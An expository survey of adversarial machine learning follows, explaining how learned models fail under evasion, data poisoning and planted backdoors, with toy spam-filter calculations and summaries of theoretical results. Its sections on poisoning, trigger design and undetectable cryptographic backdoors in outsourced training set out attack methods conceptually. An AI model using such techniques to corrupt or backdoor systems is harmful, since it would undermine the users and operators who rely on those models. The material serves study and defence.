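# How machine-learning systems fail under deliberate deception, and which failures can be predicted

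## What learning systems assume about their data

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. A spam filter built this way uses thousands of old messages, each marked as spam or wanted mail, to work out a rule for sorting new ones. Face recognition, fraud detection, medical scan analysis and the language models behind chatbots all use the same approach.

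Adversarial machine learning studies deliberate attempts to make a learned rule fail. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the earliest attacks to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and studies of simple spam filters in 2004. It limits the field to attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of learning systems, which excludes stolen passwords and ordinary software bugs.

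A learned rule can be trusted only to the extent that certain assumptions about its data hold. The most important are that future inputs resemble past ones and that nobody wrote the records to mislead. Ordinary change sometimes breaks these assumptions by accident, but a deceiver can choose which one to break and when. It is an open question how well anyone can predict the resulting failures, and from what evidence.

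### Choosing the rule with the fewest past errors

In supervised learning, the most common form of machine learning, the learner starts with n examples. Each consists of an input X (the text of a message, say) and a label Y (spam or not). A model f is a rule that turns an input into a predicted label. A loss function ℓ puts a price on each mistake; the simplest charges 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. What the user wants is a model with a low expected risk, the average loss over everything the model will ever meet:

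R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ]

The expectation runs over P, the probability distribution from which inputs and labels come. Nobody knows P, so nobody can compute R(f). What anyone can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss on the examples in hand:

R_emp(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(Xᵢ), Yᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, n

Training, in its textbook form, means searching a family of candidate models for the one with the lowest empirical risk, which is the average loss on the training examples. Empirical risk stands in for the expected loss on new examples, which can't be observed directly. This substitution relies on the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption that all examples, in training and in use, come independently from one unchanging distribution.

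As von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory*, the theory makes no assumption about the shape of P, so the data may follow any pattern. It relies entirely on assumptions about how the examples were sampled.

### What the i.i.d. assumption buys

Suppose a developer has finished a model and tries it on n fresh examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits how far the measured error can stray from the true one:

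Probability that |R_emp(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε is at most 2·e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the risk of being misled by bad luck, and solving for the margin gives ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ). With 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, this is √(3.69 / 20,000), or 0.0136. We can then be 95% confident that the measured error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error, so a model that errs on 3% of the test has a true error rate between 1.6% and 4.4%. This bound holds for a model of any size or design.

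The derivation in Seldin's *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses the assumption at three steps.

1. Each test example must have the same chance, R(f), of producing an error. This requires every example to come from P, and it requires that nobody used the test examples to choose the model.
2. The proof replaces the expectation of a product with a product of expectations. Only independence permits this.
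3. The number R(f) must describe the model's errors in use. This requires future inputs to come from P as well.

Breaking the ban on using the test set to choose the model widens the margin of error. If a developer compares a thousand models on the same 10,000 examples and keeps the best, the 95% margin grows from 1.4 percentage points to about 2.3. Seldin adds that when many research groups compete on one public data set, the whole community is using it to choose models, and that many popular data sets are "heavily overfitted" as a result.

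The formula's margin of error can be badly wrong when the test examples are not independent. If 10,000 test examples are all copies of one example, the measured error is either 0% or 100%, and adding more copies doesn't bring it closer to the true rate. The formula would still give a margin of 1.4 points for n = 10,000.

Online learning theory covers cases where the i.i.d. assumption fails. A program predicts, sees the outcome and adjusts, round after round, and the losses may follow any sequence, including one that an adversary wrote in advance. The theory guarantees a limit on regret, the gap between the program's total loss and that of the best single option, chosen in hindsight from a fixed set. If every option does badly against the adversary, the program may do badly too and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee also requires truthful feedback after each round. I.i.d. sampling therefore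 seems to be what allows a test score to predict the error rate, and online learning theory seems to offer no substitute.

### From accident to intention

Statisticians already knew that the assumption could fail. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of drug discovery, where chemists hand-pick the few compounds worth an expensive laboratory test, so the labelled examples are not a random sample. Security researchers added the case of an opponent who has a reason to make the assumption fail.

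Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, identified the weak point as stationarity, the assumption that future data will follow the distribution of the training set. This assumption, they noted, reduces prediction to minimising loss over past examples. Their running example was a program that watches network traffic for intruders. An intruder might look for traffic that the trained program lets through, or might feed it misleading traffic while it is still learning. The result might be a missed intrusion, or so many false alarms that the administrators switch the program off. Retraining on new data can help the program adapt to change, but Barreno and colleagues pointed out that it also lets whoever supplies the data influence what the program learns next.

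*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) models learning as a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender chooses a learning algorithm. The attacker, who may know which one, chooses a procedure for corrupting the training data and another for corrupting the data on which the model will be used. Learning begins after both have chosen. Unlike the usual statistical model, the game treats some of the data as chosen by someone with the algorithm in mind. The paper reports "substantial evidence" that real adversaries try to break the assumptions of independence and stationarity.

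*Adversarial Issues in Machine Learning* (Kegelmeyer, 2017), a short report from Sandia, a US national-security laboratory, states the argument most plainly. It names two fundamental assumptions of supervised learning: that test data are essentially similar to training data, and that the labels in the training data are accurate. Researchers had long worried about the first, but Kegelmeyer judged the second "perhaps less well appreciated". The second deserves a closer look because the i.i.d. assumption does not include it.

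Von Luxburg and Schölkopf allow for wrong labels. People who sort mail by hand make mistakes, so the theory treats the label as partly random. Each input x has some probability η(x) of being labelled "spam", and honest mistakes move η(x) slightly towards one half. If an annotator deliberately marks every message from one bank as spam, in both the training file and the test file, each example still comes independently from one unchanging distribution. Hoeffding's bound therefore still holds, but it bounds the rate at which the model disagrees with the annotator.

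Kegelmeyer's experiment measured this effect on 500 product-inspection records, each marked pass or fail, using a large committee of decision trees that vote. When the attacker flipped labels at random, nearly 200 had to change before accuracy on new products dropped noticeably. Accuracy in cross-validation, where one trains on part of the records and tests on the rest, fell almost in a straight line as more labels were flipped, so the damage was visible. When the attacker instead flipped whole groups of similar products, 100 flipped labels reduced accuracy on new products to about 60%, while cross-validation still showed around 90%. This is probably because the false labels were now consistent with each other, so those in the training records correctly predicted those in the test records. We can't infer how common the effect is from one small data set and one method, but the experiment shows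 that a model can score well in validation and still perform badly on new products.

### Six assumptions and the acts that break them

The pair in the Sandia report can be divided further. The table below lists six assumptions that users of a learned model commonly make, each with an act that breaks it. A statistical assumption concerns the probability distribution the data come from, so enough trustworthy data could provide evidence against it. An epistemic assumption is a belief about how the data were produced that the data alone cannot confirm.

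| Assumption | An act that breaks it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| New cases follow the same distribution as old ones | Spammers reword their messages once the filter is finished | Statistical |
| Examples are independent of one another | An attacker finds one input that works and sends it again and again | Statistical |
| Records and labels are honest | Someone files spam as wanted mail, or writes messages for the filter to learn from | Epistemic |
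| Correlations are stable | Someone produces the telltale sign without the thing it used to indicate | Epistemic |
| The examples cover the cases that matter | An attacker looks for a kind of input that the data lack | Statistical, though deciding what matters is not |
| High confidence marks a correct answer | An attacker searches for inputs on which the model is both confident and wrong | Statistical |

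For prediction, stable correlations follow from "same distribution", but the grounds for believing in them are different. Seldin gives the example that boxers seldom wear glasses, so membership of a boxing club is decent evidence of good eyesight, and a model could use it quite reliably. If an employer began to screen applicants that way, short-sighted people would join boxing clubs and membership would stop being good evidence. Nothing in the original records shows whether a sign is easy to fake.

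In the extreme case of poor coverage, one kind of input is missing from the data entirely. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the example of a data set on coffee quality in which one kind of cheap coffee never appears, so no method can learn how good it is. Such gaps are hard to detect from average accuracy. If some kind of input makes up one case in 100,000, a random test set of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. A model that fails on every such input loses only a thousandth of a percentage point of accuracy, which hardly matters to anyone until someone deliberately sends the model only inputs of that kind.

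The line between the two kinds is somewhat blurred. Anyone can check whether last month's inputs differ from the training set, but next month's inputs don't exist yet, so the assumption of "same distribution" is always partly untested. The division still helps in deciding what to do. More data of the same sort can fix a statistical weakness such as thin coverage, but it doesn't help when a liar supplied the original records and also supplies the new ones.

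### Repeating one mistake

Most research on deceptive inputs has concerned the first row of the table, where an attacker slightly alters an ordinary input and so draws from a different distribution than the one the model learned from. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, argued that this research neglects the independence assumption in i.i.d., and that an attacker can do great damage by violating that assumption alone.

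An attacker can raise a classifier's error rate without altering any images. Suppose a classifier has a 2% error rate and an attacker may submit 10,000 images. The attacker submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong, which takes 50 tries on average, and then submits that image for the remaining 9,950. The error rate over the whole run is 99.51%, even though the model has not changed and the 2% figure was accurate for independently drawn images.

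Other researchers had proposed to meet this threat by making models more accurate. Goodfellow calculates that the classifier would need a natural error rate of about one in 10,000 to hold the attacker to a 5% error rate over those 10,000 submissions. For many tasks, that is probably lower than any classifier can reach, because some inputs are truly ambiguous. The required rate falls further with longer use. Adding randomness to the answers helps only in part, because an attacker who finds a single input on which the model favours the wrong answer can keep submitting it and expect an error at least half the time.

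Researchers usually score defences by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still gets right after the strongest known attack within fixed limits. This measure considers the worst alteration of each input, but it averages over inputs drawn independently from the natural distribution. The score therefore greatly overstates the difficulty for an attacker who can also choose which input to alter. As a remedy, Goodfellow proposed a model that keeps changing after release, which he presented as a direction for research and illustrated with a toy defence.

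How much this matters depends on the situation, and Goodfellow compares two cases. At a guarded entrance with a face-recognition camera, an intruder who tries one pair of misleading glasses after another is likely to be arrested, so there is little chance to find a mistake and reuse it. Most of this protection is lost if the intruder can buy a copy of the system and practise at home. A website that screens uploads for faked images is far more vulnerable. Forgers can upload candidates from anonymous accounts at no risk, see which get through, and circulate a successful fake widely as an image that passed the detector.

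### Who changes what, and when

Comparisons of this sort require a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Without one, a claim that a system is "secure" has no definite meaning. NIST classifies attackers by similar criteria. Some know everything about the model, including its internal parameters (a "white-box" attack). Others can only submit inputs and see the outputs, or know even less ("black-box"). For altered inputs, the threat model usually includes a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed, such as 8/255 of the brightness range for each pixel of an image.

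Three terms describe the main ways in which data can come to mislead a model.

- **Data poisoning** happens before or during training. An attacker adds or alters training examples so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The contamination rate is the share of the training data that the attacker controls.
- **Evasion** happens after training. The model stays as it is, and an attacker changes an input so that the model gets it wrong. The result is an adversarial example, usually one that a person would still read correctly.
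- **Natural distribution shift** is a difference between the training data and the data in use that nobody designed to cause errors. A hospital buys a new scanner, or slang changes.

A backdoor combines the first two. The attacker plants a behaviour during training that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, the trigger, and later supplies that trigger. People can also cause natural shift without deceiving anyone. Seldin gives the example of a model that predicts congestion on a network link. Once operators reroute traffic in response to its predictions, the predictions are no longer true.

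Natural shift does not depend on where a model is weak, whereas an attacker looks for the weakness. The definitions therefore give no reason to treat an attack as a severe case of natural shift, or to take good performance under one as evidence about the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a survey of deep-learning theory, makes the related point that a guarantee of robustness may require a threat model that natural shift does not imply. Experiments are needed to determine whether models that perform well under one also perform well under the other in practice.

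### A spam filter small enough to check by hand

A toy example makes the difference between evasion and poisoning concrete. Imagine a filter that gives every word a weight, the logarithm of a ratio: how often the word occurs in spam, divided by how often it occurs in wanted mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and rejects the message if the total is above zero. (This treats spam and wanted mail as equally common to begin with.)

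One suspicious word occurs 100 times as often in spam as in wanted mail, so its weight is ln 100, or 4.6. Some innocent words, such as "meeting" and "Tuesday", occur half as often in spam as in wanted mail, so each has a weight of ln ½, or −0.7. A message with the suspicious word alone scores 4.6 and goes to the spam folder. With six innocent words added, it scores 4.6 − 4.2 = 0.4 and is still filtered as spam. With seven, it scores 4.6 − 4.9 = −0.3, and the filter accepts it.

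In this attack, called evasion, the spammer leaves the filter unchanged, and every weight in it is still a correct summary of past mail. Innocent words used to occur in wanted mail because of what people were writing about, but now they occur in spam because a spammer put them there. Adding the weights also assumes that each word is a separate piece of evidence. The filter therefore treats the seven innocent words as seven pieces of evidence, although they all result from the spammer's decision to include them. A human reader would see at once that "meeting" and "Tuesday" at the foot of an advertisement are not evidence that the message is legitimate.

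Poisoning changes the weights themselves. Suppose the filter learned from 1,000 spam messages, 100 of which contained the suspicious word, and 1,000 wanted messages, one of which did, giving the ratio of 100. If 19 more spam messages with the word enter the training set labeled "wanted", the word occurs in 20 of 1,019 messages with that label. The ratio drops to about 5, and the weight falls from 4.6 to 1.6. Three innocent words are then enough, where seven were needed before. The mislabeled messages make up less than 1% of the training set, but they have a large effect because the word was so rare in wanted mail that they outnumber the one genuine example.

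An attacker can corrupt a spam filter without any false labels. Suppose that "meeting" occurs in 100 of the 1,000 wanted messages and 50 of the 1,000 spam messages, and that an attacker sends 100 pieces of spam containing it, which the user correctly marks as spam. The word now occurs in 150 of 1,100 spam messages, and its weight moves from −0.7 to +0.3, so it makes ordinary mail about meetings look slightly suspect. Huang and colleagues describe this mechanism in SpamBayes, a real filter that scored words in a similar way. Training it on spam full of everyday words raised the spam scores of all those words, which made the user more likely to lose legitimate mail and turn the filter off. The labels were all correct, so checking them would not have revealed that the messages were sent to corrupt the filter.

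### Four things one might predict

To call a failure "predictable" can mean at least four things, and the toy filter separates them rather well.

One might predict that a failure exists. For a spam filter that adds up word weights, this takes only simple algebra. If some words have negative weights and messages can be any length, adding enough of those words to any spam message will make the filter accept it. Anyone could have proved this before the first spammer tried it.

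When data are drawn independently from an unchanging distribution, the failure rate can be predicted within a known margin using Hoeffding's bound. Against an opponent, the rate depends on how many people attack, what they know and how often they repeat what works, so predicting it partly requires predicting human behaviour. Goodfellow's jump from 2% to 99.51% illustrates this dependence.

One might predict what kind of failure will happen without knowing how often it will. A spammer can't easily drop the sales pitch but can easily add to it, so padding the message with innocent words is a better guess than, say, removing all the suspicious ones. Such predictions come from considering how the model works, what the attacker wants, and how hard each change is to make.

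Finally, one might predict **which input triggers the failure**. Anyone who has the weights can add up a message's score, see which side of zero it falls on, and so tell what the filter will do. To know that the filter will be wrong, one also needs the true label, and to know this in advance, one needs the message, which the spammer may not have written yet.

The difference between the second and the fourth of these matters most in practice. Aggregate prediction forecasts the rate or trend of failures, while instance prediction forecasts which particular input will fail. Aggregate prediction is enough for an insurer. A guard using face recognition to check one person needs instance prediction, because he can't determine from a 2% error rate, however well established, whether the system will fail on that person's face.

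## What can be proved about corrupted training data

An attacker usually controls only part of the data a model learns from. For some learning tasks, mathematicians can prove how much harm any attacker could do, at most, with a given share of the data. The oldest results, from the 1960s, concern the simplest task, estimating an average.

### One bad value among a thousand

Peter Huber proposed the standard model of contamination in 1964. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) describes it as a mixture in which a share 1 − η of the data comes from an honest distribution and the remaining share η, the contamination rate, comes from any distribution the attacker chooses. Huber's attacker can add data but can't read or delete anyone else's, like someone who posts web pages for a crawler to collect. Under strong contamination, a harsher version, the attacker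 first inspects the honest sample and then replaces any share η of it, as an insider with access to the database might.

The average of 1,000 measurements from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, will be close to 0. If an attacker replaces one measurement with 1,000,000, the average jumps to about 1,000, and a larger false value would move it further, without limit.

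The median behaves much better. Suppose that 1% of the data are false and enormously large. Half of all the data must lie below the median m, and everything down there is honest, so

0.99 · Φ(m) = 0.5

where Φ(m) is the share of a standard normal distribution below m. This gives Φ(m) = 0.505 and m ≈ 0.013. Making the false values larger has no further effect, so 1% contamination moves the median by at most about 0.013 standard deviations. Under strong contamination the attacker can also delete values from the lower half, which pushes the median up to the honest data's 51st percentile, or 0.025.

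With only 1,000 values, chance alone typically moves the median by about 0.04, so the attack would be hard to notice. More data would shrink the chance error but not the 0.013 shift from the attack. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) shows that every estimator has a minimum error of this kind. Given two normal distributions whose means differ by roughly η, an attacker can choose false data for each so that the two mixtures are identical, and even an infinite sample can't reveal which mean is the true one.

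### Why many dimensions make it harder

A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 numbers. Suppose we estimate the average image by taking the median of each pixel separately, to limit the effect of corrupted images. Assume that honest pixels vary independently, each with standard deviation 1. If an attacker controls 1% of the images and makes them far too bright everywhere, each pixel's median is too high by about 0.0127. The distance between the estimated image and the true average is then 0.0127 × √10,000, or 1.27. In d dimensions, with a fraction η of the images corrupted, the error grows as η√d, so this method is excellent for estimating one number but poor for 10,000.

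Removing the obvious outliers first doesn't solve the problem. In 10,000 dimensions, a genuine image typically lies about √10,000 = 100 from the centre. An attacker can place false images at the same distance, all in one direction, so that none is unusually far out. If 1% of the images are false, they move the average by 1% of 100, or 1.

Kamath recounts that until 2016, every known method either had an error that grew with dimension or took impractically long to run. The Tukey median, the point most central to the data when viewed from every direction, has an error of order η in any number of dimensions. But computing it is NP-hard, so in practice it can't be used with even a moderate number of dimensions. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) introduced a fast method with nearly the same accuracy.

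Their method finds the direction in which the data vary most. In the example, honest images have a variance of 1 in every direction. The false images add about 0.01 × 100², or 100, to the variance in the one direction they share. The algorithm removes points that are extreme along that direction and repeats the process. When no direction has excess variance, it returns the average of the remaining points. Some false points may survive, but they can't shift the average much, because a few points could do that only if they were all far out in the same direction, which would inflate the variance.

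| Estimator | Error added by contamination | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Unlimited | Fast |
| Median of each coordinate | Up to order η√d | Fast |
| Geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to the data) | Up to order η√d | Fast |
| Tukey median | Order η | Intractable in moderate dimensions |
| Filtering by variance | Order η√ln(1/η) | Polynomial time |

At 1% contamination, the error term η√ln(1/η) is about 0.021 in any dimension, ignoring a constant factor. Sampling error adds a term of order √(d/n) for n examples in d dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions, reducing that term to 0.021 takes more than 20 million examples.

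Training a neural network involves averaging gradients, which are lists of the small changes to each parameter that would reduce the error on an example. Kamath accordingly treats mean estimation as a building block of more complex procedures. But the guarantee above assumes that honest data follow a normal distribution with known spread. If we know only that their variance is bounded, Diakonikolas and Kane show that the floor rises to order √η, which at 1% contamination is 0.1 instead of 0.01, because the attacker can hide among the rare extreme values that honest data may contain. Gradients are probably closer to this second case, and their distribution changes during training. A filter might also discard honest examples because they are unusual.

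### Kearns and Li's limit

For classifiers, Kearns and Li proved a limit that holds for any algorithm that settles on a fixed rule. In their model, called malicious noise, each training example has a probability η of coming from the attacker, who writes both the input and the label. A learner that must keep its error rate below e, whatever the honest data look like, can succeed only if

η < e / (1 + e)

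For an error target of 10%, the attacker's share must stay below 0.1/1.1, or 9.1%.

The proof uses two situations that produce the same data. Suppose one standard invoice makes up 10% of all mail. In the first situation the invoice is spam, and in the second it is legitimate, with everything else unchanged. Out of 1,000 honest messages in the first situation, 100 are invoices marked "spam", and the attacker adds 100 more marked "wanted". In the second, the honest invoices are marked "wanted" and the attacker's are marked "spam". Either way the learner receives 1,100 messages, including 100 invoices marked "spam" and 100 marked "wanted", so any rule it adopts for invoices is wrong in one of the two situations, where it misjudges 10% of the mail. The attacker wrote 100 of the 1,100 messages, or 9.1%.

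An attacker who can overwrite honest examples needs to corrupt even less data. Relabelling 50 of the original 100 invoices, which is 5% of the whole dataset, produces the same tie.

A larger network or more data from the same sources wouldn't break the tie, but outside information would, such as from phoning a few of the recipients. The theorem proves that a failure exists, but not how often real data make it possible. The attacker needs a group of inputs that is large enough to matter and whose correct label can't be inferred from anything else. Real invoices share words with other messages, which may help the learner or mislead it further. A contamination rate below the limit doesn't imply safety either, because the theorem gives only a necessary condition and the target is an average error rate. An attacker who cares about a single message can succeed with much less contamination.

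### Attacks on one chosen input

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) analyses this kind of attacker. A training set and one test input are drawn at random. The attacker sees both, along with the test input's correct label, and can alter up to a fraction η of the training examples. The learner then trains on the altered set and labels the test input.

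The best achievable error depends on how rich the learner's family of rules is. Richness is usually measured by the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs to which the rules can assign every possible combination of labels. For rules that split a plane with a straight line, d is 3.

Hanneke and co-authors proved in 2022 that when some rule in the family labels everything correctly, the best achievable error is of order dη. To see where the factor d comes from, suppose there are d rare kinds of message, each making up a share η of the mail. An attacker can wipe out the training examples of only one kind, but one who knows the target can choose the kind it belongs to, and the learner then has to guess. A random message belongs to one of the d kinds with probability dη.

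In the agnostic case, the family may not contain a perfect rule, so we measure how much the learner's error exceeds that of the best rule in the family. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that the lowest achievable excess error is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. With d = 20 and η = 0.1%, the two rates, dη and √(dη), are 2% and 14%, ignoring constants. Neither rate falls to zero as the training set grows.

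A deterministic learner, which always gives the same answer to the same data, cannot achieve the agnostic rate. Consider a learner that sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, of which an attacker may change 1%, and must predict one more toss that the attacker has already seen. An obvious strategy is to predict whichever side came up more often. But the number of heads has a standard deviation of only 50, and the attacker can shift it by 100. If the next toss is heads, for example, he can make tails the majority whenever there were originally fewer than 5,100 heads, which happens about 98% of the time. The learner is then wrong about 98% of the time, while random guessing would be wrong only half the time. Hanneke and co-authors showed that every deterministic learner is vulnerable to an attack of this kind.

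Randomness removes the sharp threshold. The learner can predict heads with a probability that rises steadily from 0, when 40% of the tosses are heads, to 1, when 60% are. Changing 1% of the tosses then changes this probability by only 5 percentage points, and the error rate on the fair coin goes from 50% to 55%. However, the learner now sometimes predicts the less likely side of a slightly biased coin. If the probability rises over a range of width w, this adds an error of order w on such coins, and the attacker can add about η/w. The two are equal when w is about √η, which gives the square root in the theorem. With d coins, the attacker can make all the changes to the tosses of the one that matters, so η becomes dη.

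Chornomaz and colleagues also show that, for a suitably designed learner, the guarantee holds even if the attacker sees the learner's random bits before altering the data. The distribution of examples is already fixed by then, so the attacker can't tailor it to those bits.

The theorem gives a good reason to expect that targeted attacks need little corrupted data, and to distrust a system whose answer flips at a sharp threshold. But it gives no useful number for a large network. The VC dimension grows with the number of parameters, so for a network with billions of them dη exceeds 1 at any realistic contamination rate, and the bound permits an error rate of 100%. Ordinary training involves randomness, such as the starting values of the parameters, but nobody designed it to smooth out predictions in this way. The theorem also concerns the average over random targets, so it can't predict whether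 an attack on a particular target will succeed.

### How fast damage grows with the poison rate

The results above concern the worst case. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) study how damage ordinarily grows with the share of training data that is poisoned. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, they begin by proving that in a smooth model the damage should grow as the square of the poison rate, so doubling the rate should quadruple the damage. They call this the analyticity barrier.

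If a model estimates an average from data in which the honest values average 0 and a share η of poison averages m, the estimate moves to ηm, and its squared error is η²m². More generally, a model trained on clean data is at a minimum of the clean loss, and a little poison moves it away by a distance proportional to η. The slope at a smooth minimum is zero, so the clean loss rises only as the square of that distance. If the loss on the clean and the poisoned data is analytic (smooth enough to equal its own power series) and the clean loss curves upward in every direction at its minimum, the increase contains only whole-number powers of η, and the zero slope rules out the first power.

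Experiments by Halder and colleagues had prompted the proof. They had trained language models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing various amounts of poison, either gibberish or unexpected switches into French. They compared each one with a model trained without poison but with the same design, amount of training text and schedule. Their measure was perplexity on clean text, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next token. The relative increase in perplexity fitted a power law, C·ηᵃ, but a was not a whole number. It started near 1, then fell over the course of training in smaller models and rose in larger ones.

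The exponent strongly affects extrapolation. If damage is measured at a poison rate of 1%, the predicted damage at 0.01% is 100 times smaller with an exponent of 1 and 10,000 times smaller with an exponent of 2.

Heavy-tailed data can produce such exponents. In heavy-tailed data, very large values are rare but not negligible: the chance of exceeding u falls as a power, u^(−q), and not exponentially. A learner that wants to limit the influence of poison can clip every value at some level τ. Clipping throws away honest information from the tail, causing an error of order τ^(−(q−1)). It also lets each poisoned example contribute up to τ, which causes an error of order ητ. The best τ balances the two and therefore depends on η, at about η^(−1/q). Substituting this and squaring the error gives damage of order

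η^(2 − 2/q)

For q = 2 the exponent is 1, and for q = 3 it is 4/3. As the tail gets lighter, q grows and the exponent rises back toward 2. The proof of the barrier fails here because the best clipping level grows without bound as η goes to zero, so the problem is no longer smooth at η = 0.

That calculation assumes plenty of data for every parameter. Halder and colleagues solved a model in which each example bears on just one of many parameters, and found a second exponent when data are scarce. With ample data, every parameter receives a little poison, heavily diluted by honest examples. If instead the ratio of parameters to examples stays fixed while η shrinks, most parameters receive no poison at all. A share of order η receives some, with too few honest examples to outweigh it, and each of these has a squared error of order τ². The total damage is then of order τ^(−q) + ητ², and the best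 τ gives

η^(q/(q + 2))

For q = 2 this is the square root of η, whereas with ample data it was η itself. The two limits do not commute, meaning that the exponent depends on whether the data is made ample before or after the poison is made rare. No real data set is at either limit, so in practice the exponent depends on whether poison is rare compared with the ratio of parameters to examples. Simulations of the solvable model matched both exponents and showed a gradual crossover between them.

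The link to real language models is more speculative. Halder and colleagues argue that stopping training after a finite time acts like clipping, because directions in which the loss curves only slightly take longest to learn. Measurements on a model of about 168 million parameters suggested a heavy tail of such directions. The argument also assumes that training happened to last about as long as the theory requires for the fractional exponent to appear. There may be simpler explanations. For example, a network that stops training early has not reached a minimum of the loss, which adds a term proportional to η, and the sum of a linear and a squared term can look like a fractional power over a short range of poison rates. That wouldn't explain exponents below 1. Halder and colleagues say that behaviour at very small poison rates needs more experiments.

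Their law makes an aggregate prediction, about a model's average quality on clean text. It can't predict whether a backdoor will work, since a nearly constant number of poisoned documents may be enough to plant one, however large the data set is.

### When a stronger trigger works less well

To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a trigger to some training examples and gives them the label he wants. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) proves that, beyond a certain point, making the trigger more conspicuous weakens the attack, although one would expect a more conspicuous trigger to be easier to learn and so more effective.

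They study classifiers that add up weighted features, trained on two bell-shaped clouds of data with about as many dimensions as examples. The attacker chooses the trigger's strength α in training, but its strength in use is fixed, since a sticker on a road sign can only be so big. For a classifier trained with squared loss, the weight that it gives to the trigger is approximately

Aα / (B + Cα²)

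where A, B and C depend on the data, the direction of the trigger and the contamination rate. The weight rises at first, peaks at α = √(B/C) and then declines towards zero.

The model learns very little from a very weak trigger. A very strong one makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that a small weight on the trigger is enough. If the trigger is ten times as strong in training, about a tenth of the weight produces the same score. But the trigger's strength in use is modest and fixed, so a tenth of the weight has a tenth of the effect. The decline therefore occurs because the trigger is stronger in training than in use. If the attacker could use the strong trigger in both, the formula implies that its effect (the weight times α) would keep rising towards a plateau.

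The theory also predicts that accuracy on clean inputs improves as the training trigger gets stronger, because poisoned examples that are easy to classify distort the rest of the model less. It further predicts that a trigger of a given strength works best in the direction in which unpoisoned data vary least. Flynn and colleagues found all three patterns in ResNet-18, an 18-layer image-recognition network, which they trained on two classes of small photographs with 5% contamination.

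This result predicts the kind of failure. The mathematics covers linear scoring rules, and the experiment shows only that a deep network behaves similarly in one setting. Neither shows where the peak lies for another network, which a defender would need to know, and an attacker who can experiment will presumably find it by trial and error.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor that the customer cannot detect by inspecting the finished model. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by changing a few insignificant digits in the application, such as the last digits of the amount.

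The first construction works for any model and uses digital signatures, which let the holder of a secret key mark a message so that anyone can check the mark but nobody else can produce one. The firm adds a component that checks whether certain digits of the input form a valid signature of the rest, and changes the original model's answer only if they do. Without the key, finding even one input on which the two models differ would mean forging a signature, so tests that only submit inputs and look at the outputs will not detect the change. Studying some doctored applications doesn't help anyone without the key make a new one, either.

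A customer who can read the model's internal parameters might notice the extra component. The second construction prevents this for models that use a method called random Fourier features. Such a model computes many randomly chosen wave-like functions of the input and learns only how much weight to give each. The dishonest firm uses the correct data and runs the correct algorithm, but draws its "random" numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. A small change to the input along a secret direction then reverses the answer.

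Goldwasser and colleagues show by reduction that any efficient test that can tell the doctored model from an honest one, even with full access to the parameters and training data, would also solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. An efficient solution to that problem would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers assume that no efficient algorithm can solve these lattice problems in the worst case. If the assumption is wrong, the guarantee fails. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model, so an exhaustive search might still succeed but would take impossibly long. A similar construction for neural networks with one hidden layer rests on a different assumption, that it is hard to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network.

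The result rules out any general method of certifying models from untrusted suppliers by inspection alone. It doesn't prove that such backdoors can escape inspection in the deep networks companies use, because the stronger construction covers only two simple kinds of model. A customer may also still be able to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. The customer could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the firm ran the training correctly, though such proofs take a lot of computation. Adding noise to each input may disrupt the secret signal if the customer knows how large the attacker's changes can be. A little extra training is less promising, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that backdoors based on signatures can survive it.

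The firm in this story controls the training process. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that someone who can only poison the data is in a weaker position. If information about the trigger reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, the model has to learn to recognise the trigger from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training procedure and learn to recognise it too. The attacker therefore cannot install a trigger that is too hard for this defender to learn. In Kaneko's tests on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, a rule based on one secret position in the input became easier to install and to reconstruct at the same rate. With a rule built on a hard cryptographic problem, both attacker and defender did no better than chance.

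The theorem requires the poisoned examples to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor will operate, so it doesn't cover an attacker who also tailors the inputs to a secret key. It also assumes the defender has a supply of inputs labeled by whether they contain the trigger. Someone who has just downloaded a model has no such inputs, and may not know that a trigger exists.

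## What can be proved about altered inputs

Evasion attacks, which alter the inputs to a trained model, became prominent around 2013, when researchers showed that image classifiers can fail after changes too small for a person to notice. Since then, mathematicians have tried to prove that such failures are unavoidable, or to work out what it would take to avoid them.

### Many small changes in one direction

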